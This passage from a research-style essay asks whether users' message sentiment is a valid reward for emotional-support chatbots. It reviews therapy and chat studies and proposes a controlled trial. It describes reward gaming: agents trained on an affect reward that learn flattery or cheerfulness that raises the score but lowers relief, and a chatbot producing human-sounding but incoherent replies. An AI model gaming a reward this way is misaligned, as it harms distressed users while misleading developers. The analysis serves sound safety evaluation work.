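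A user's words are most affected by the agent's tone when the user is discussing something painful. Probably users sometimes only match the agent's tone and sometimes feel better because of it. The change in wording is a sign of relief only in the second case. In the first, an affect reward trains the agent to sound cheerful.

The happiness ratings help a little in separating the two. The user's sentiment still predicted happiness after Heffner and colleagues controlled for the chatbot's, so the user's words did not merely echo the chatbot's. The chatbot's sentiment also predicted happiness after they controlled for the user's, which could mean that a positive tone cheers people up. But the chatbot was also responding to the user, so its tone may have reflected part of the user's mood that the rating of the user's words missed.

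### What the chat study leaves out

People rated their general happiness and current mood when they joined the study, but rated their momentary happiness only after each conversation, so it is impossible to tell how much a given conversation changed it. The study also had no follow-up, and Heffner and colleagues say that short-term gains may not last.

The comparison with journaling has weaknesses too. Chatters had about five minutes between being reminded of something painful and rating their happiness, compared with one minute for journalers, so some of the chatters' advantage on painful topics could come from the extra time. The chatters were also older (45 on average, compared with 37) and less likely to be women (43%, compared with 62%). Heffner and colleagues say they assigned topics at random but don't say that they assigned people at random to chat or journal. The larger advantage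 on negative topics did remain after they adjusted for age, gender, education and depression.

They also excluded anyone who gave the same happiness rating every time. These people may not have been paying attention, but some may have written increasingly positive messages while feeling no different, and designers most need to know about those users.

Finally, the participants were recalling hard times because a study asked them to. Someone who is frightened during the conversation may be harder to cheer up, and more likely to pretend out of politeness that the conversation helped.

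### A cheap test on ESConv

Because the seekers in ESConv rated their distress before and after chatting, a designer can compare a classifier with people who had brought a problem of their own. The test has three steps:

1. Score every seeker message and compute the reward for each conversation, for instance the last valence minus the first.
2. Correlate it with the fall in the seeker's intensity rating, adjusting for the starting intensity, because someone who starts at 5 can improve more than someone who starts at 2.
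3. Repeat this without the closing turns. If the correlation hardly changes, the classifier is picking up more than goodbyes.

Seekers gave star ratings during the chat, so the designer can run a stricter test by checking whether a person's messages become more positive after support they rated highly. This within-person comparison is closer to what is needed for a reward than a comparison between people.

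A weak result on the intensity ratings would be hard to interpret. Distress fell in most of ESConv's conversations, so the outcome varies little, and even a good score would correlate weakly with it. The designer should also leave out the conversations whose ratings Liu and colleagues revised by hand, if they can be identified in the data.

### From a better mood to less distress

A classifier could correctly read a user's message as happier, but that is of little use if the user's distress returns by morning. Psychotherapy researchers have the best evidence on whether language tracks lasting relief, because their clients fill in symptom questionnaires for weeks. *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy* lists 12 articles that relate language to treatment outcomes, ten of which used patients' own reports.

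Faust and colleagues analysed 751 recorded online sessions with 94 clients. A classifier scored each utterance from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), and they averaged each speaker's scores over the session, giving longer utterances more weight. Before each session, clients also completed the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire about distress, relationships and daily functioning. Client sentiment had a correlation of −0.31 with the total OQ-45 score and −0.34 with the symptom score, so more distressed clients tended to use more negative language. Sentiment accounted for about a tenth of the variation in distress.

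The questionnaire covers the week before the session, so this correlation is evidence that distressed people sound distressed, but not that people whose language becomes more positive during a session feel better afterwards.

An excerpt from one session also shows how the classifier can misread improvement. The client says "there is less overwhelm because of that intention to observe", and the classifier labels it negative. It gives the same label to a remark that recent conversations had been eye-opening. Faust and colleagues expect such errors to matter less when they average over a session, but an affect reward that depends on a few messages would not benefit from that averaging.

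### Symptoms over two months of therapy

Vartiainen and colleagues had far more data, from 6,229 clients who exchanged text messages with licensed therapists on the Talkspace platform. About every three weeks, clients filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety. The combined score, which ranges from 0 to 45, fell on average from 22.2 to 15.2 over about two months. The researchers compared 13 ways of scoring sentiment, first on 3,729 clients and then on the other 2,500 to check the results.

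They separated two relationships that an ordinary correlation mixes together. One is whether clients who write more positively than *other clients* have fewer symptoms. The other is whether clients have fewer symptoms when they write more positively than *they usually do*. The table gives standardised coefficients for five of the 13 scorers in the larger group. Negative numbers in the two middle columns mean more positive language went with fewer symptoms.

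| Scorer | Compared with other clients | Compared with the client's usual language | Change in sentiment over therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (rule-based) | −0.40 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, two labels | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| DistilBERT (small neural classifier) | −0.34 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| Naive Bayes (simple word statistics) | −0.26 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| LIWC (counts emotion words) | −0.22 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

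Clients who wrote more positively had fewer symptoms, and this held for all 13 scorers in both groups. This is strong evidence that sentiment is related to distress.

The relationship within a person is much weaker. When a client's language was one standard deviation more positive than usual, their symptoms were at most about 0.09 standard deviations lower, which is less than one point on the 45-point scale. An affect reward depends on this weaker relationship because an agent can't choose happier users.

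The choice of scorer also mattered more for tracking change than for comparing clients. The Llama model was nearly the best at telling clients with many symptoms from clients with few, but its scores hardly rose during therapy, even though the average client improved by seven points. A designer who tested scorers only on how well they pick out distressed people might choose one that can't detect improvement. Vartiainen and colleagues had the model give only two labels, and they suggest that a prompt allowing finer ratings might do better.

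Clients' negative sentiment fell during therapy, while their positive sentiment didn't change significantly. A reward equal to the probability of joy would have missed most of this improvement. A valence score that subtracts the unpleasant emotions is more likely to detect it.

Vartiainen and colleagues also tested whether language or symptoms changed first. In the middle of treatment, clients who used more positive language than usual tended to have fewer symptoms at the next questionnaire. The effect was about −0.15 between the third and fourth measurements in both groups of clients, which counts as large for this kind of model. Symptoms rarely predicted later language. This is the best evidence that inferred emotion tracks relief, but they had not planned the analysis in advance. Language also did not predict later symptoms in the first wave, which alone covers more contact than most support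 chats.

Positive language can come before an improvement without causing it. A client who finds a new job may write about it cheerfully before the change appears in a questionnaire. Vartiainen and colleagues say that establishing a cause would take an experiment.

### Painful talk

Some people may need to sound worse before they feel better. Vartiainen and colleagues note that good therapy involves engaging with negative emotions as well as encouraging positive ones, and that a brief rise in negative feeling can be a sign that someone is working through a problem. But they didn't measure whether painful conversations led to improvement.

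Three-week averages could easily hide a short drop in positive emotion. Suppose a client spends one evening writing about an assault and then writes more lightly for the next 20 days. The average rises and the symptoms ease, which fits the overall pattern, yet an affect reward computed that evening would have penalised the agent for that conversation. Evidence about three-week averages therefore doesn't justify rewarding positivity message by message.

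Faust and colleagues describe another 2024 study, by Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, in which clients whose expressed negative emotion more closely matched the negative emotion they reported tended to improve more. If that result is reliable, it is a reason for an agent to help people put bad feelings into words, which a reward for positive words discourages. It may also mean that the score is least accurate for the people who are improving least.

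*Systematic review of machine learning utilization within outpatient psychodynamic psychotherapy research* describes an earlier study by the same research group, which analysed 873 sessions with 58 patients. Sessions with more positive topics were associated with better functioning and less distress, and sessions with more negative topics with more distress. These results are equally consistent with positive conversation helping people and with people who feel well having nicer things to talk about.

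### The case for the signal

The evidence is good enough to take the score seriously. Sentiment is related to distress in the expected direction in each of these groups of therapy clients, and the relationship appears with scorers as different as word counts and neural networks. It is modest partly because questionnaires and moods are noisy, so even a perfect scorer would not reach a correlation of 1.

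Positive emotion may also contribute to improvement as well as result from it. *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts* reviews longitudinal studies in which positive emotions strengthened the working relationship between client and therapist, and a better relationship led to more positive emotions. According to the review, positive emotions can also increase people's motivation to pursue shared goals. A support agent that leaves a user a little more hopeful may make them more likely to call a friend or book an appointment.

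Clients skip questionnaires, but as Faust and colleagues point out, transcripts don't have these gaps. A classifier can therefore score every conversation. Developers can use these scores to monitor thousands of conversations if the agent was never trained on them. If average sentiment at the end of a chat drops after a software update, something has probably gone wrong, even though the score isn't very informative about any one user.

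### What training does to the correlation

A correlation between inferred emotion and relief in ordinary chats mostly reflects differences between users and what is happening in their lives, whereas training changes only what the agent says. Training can therefore move the two in opposite directions even if they are positively correlated in ordinary chats, as in this invented example, where relief is also on a scale from 0 to 1.

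| User | Agent's response | Score | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about an exam | Asks a question | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Worried about an exam | Pays a compliment | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recently bereaved | Asks a question | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Recently bereaved | Pays a compliment | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Across the four conversations, the correlation between score and relief is 0.88, far higher than any correlation in the studies above. Yet for both users the compliment raises the score by 0.10 and lowers relief by 0.10. An agent that learns to always give the compliment raises the average score from 0.45 to 0.50 and lowers average relief from 0.40 to 0.35.

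Checking the correlation again after training wouldn't reveal the loss of relief. Only the two compliment rows remain, and in those the user with the higher score still has more relief, so the correlation is perfect. A developer can find the loss only by comparing the relief of the trained agent's users with that of the original agent's users.

Under a KL penalty with weight c, there is a simple formula for what happens when training is light:

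change in average relief ≈ covariance(relief, reward) / c

The covariance here is over the different responses the original model might give to the *same* user at the same point. Light training helps if higher-scoring responses tend to bring more relief, and does harm from the start if they tend to bring less. The correlation between score and relief across users doesn't enter the formula. Stronger training changes the covariance, because the agent now gives responses that were once rare, and nobody measured relief after those.

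None of the studies in this section estimates that covariance. Heffner and colleagues' 0.47 comes from comparing different people, as does most of the relationship in Faust and colleagues' sessions. Comparing Talkspace clients with their own usual language comes closer, but the relationship is several times weaker and still includes the effects of everything else that changed in the clients' lives.

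Therapists' language illustrates a correlation that training would break. For eight of the 13 scorers in the larger Talkspace group, the therapist's sentiment tracked changes in the client's symptoms more closely than the client's own words did. Vartiainen and colleagues think therapists were probably adapting to their clients, using a lighter tone as the clients got better. But they also suggest that therapists might consciously adopt a more optimistic tone. An agent trained to do that would sound optimistic with everyone, including clients whose therapists had good reason to be serious.

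The few results from trained agents are consistent with this. In the MIT chatbot logs, upvotes correlated with positive replies from users. Yet users replied more positively to the bots trained with a KL penalty than to the original model, and gave them fewer upvotes. These were casual chats, so the results may not hold for people in distress.

A scorer can also fail in ways that its training data didn't reveal. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a companion chatbot, with one reward from a model that judged whether a reply sounded human. When this judge had learned from sentences without their conversations, it relied on surface style, and the chatbot produced replies that sounded human but didn't make sense in context. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by showing the judge whole conversations and by swapping users' last messages between dialogues,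 so that it had to check whether a reply fitted. They could see the problem because an incoherent reply is obvious to a reader, whereas a reply that draws thanks without bringing relief looks fine.

### A trial that would settle it

The direct test is to train two agents that differ only in the affect reward and ask their users how they feel. Both agents should start from the same language model and have the same coherence and safety rewards and KL penalty. Because two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different agents, the developer should repeat each run several times and divide the users among the runs.

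Participants should have a problem that is troubling them now. A computer randomly assigns each of them to one of the agents, or to a third group who write about their problem for the same length of time. The writing group shows how much people would have improved anyway. Neither the participants nor the people analysing the data should know which agent is which.

Participants rate their distress about the problem from 0 to 10 just before the conversation, just after it, and a week later. The wording should make clear that 10 is the worst, since some of ESConv's seekers apparently read the scale the wrong way round. Participants should give the ratings on a separate form, because they may answer politely if the agent asks, as people do when they say goodbye. The OQ-45 would be a useful addition at the start and after a week. It is sensitive enough to use weekly, with an established threshold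 for real change of 14 points out of 180.

A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the agents would be worth detecting, and the trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of doing so. If people's starting ratings correlate at 0.5 with their later ones, adjusting for them reduces this to about 295. If 30% don't answer after a week, the developer has to recruit about 420 per group, or 1,260 in all. Recruiting that many people is expensive compared with running a classifier, but it is about a fifth of the number of clients in the Talkspace study.

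People who felt worse may be less likely to answer the follow-up, which would make the agent that upset more people look better than it was. The developer should pay everyone the same for answering, whatever they report, and compare response rates between the groups. The analysis must also include people who leave mid-conversation, since excluding them would favor an agent that drives away its unhappiest users.

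Suppose the affect reward raises the score, as it almost certainly will. The ratings then distinguish these cases, with each agent's users compared to those of the agent trained without the reward:

| Distress just after the chat | Distress a week later | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The reward brings relief |
| Lower | The same | The reward improves mood for a short time |
| The same | The same | The reward changes what people write and not how they feel |
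| Lower | Higher | The reward makes people feel better now at a later cost |

A test that ends with the conversation would be most wrong about the fourth case, which could happen if the agent cheers people up by persuading them that a problem can wait.

The developer can also compare users of the two agents whose conversations got the same score. If the trained agent's users report more distress, training has inflated the score, and the size of the gap measures by how much. Even if the agents do equally well overall, the developer can use this gap to decide how far to discount the score when monitoring the trained agent.

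Before the trial starts, the trained agent should pass the checks for exploitation. People in immediate danger need a human helper and should be excluded from the trial. Someone should read conversations as they come in and be able to stop the trial. If it runs to the end, the developer will also have nearly 900 people's accounts of how they felt a week later, about two thirds of them with a transcript. The developer could use these to train a new scorer to predict how people feel a week later instead of how positive the last message sounds.
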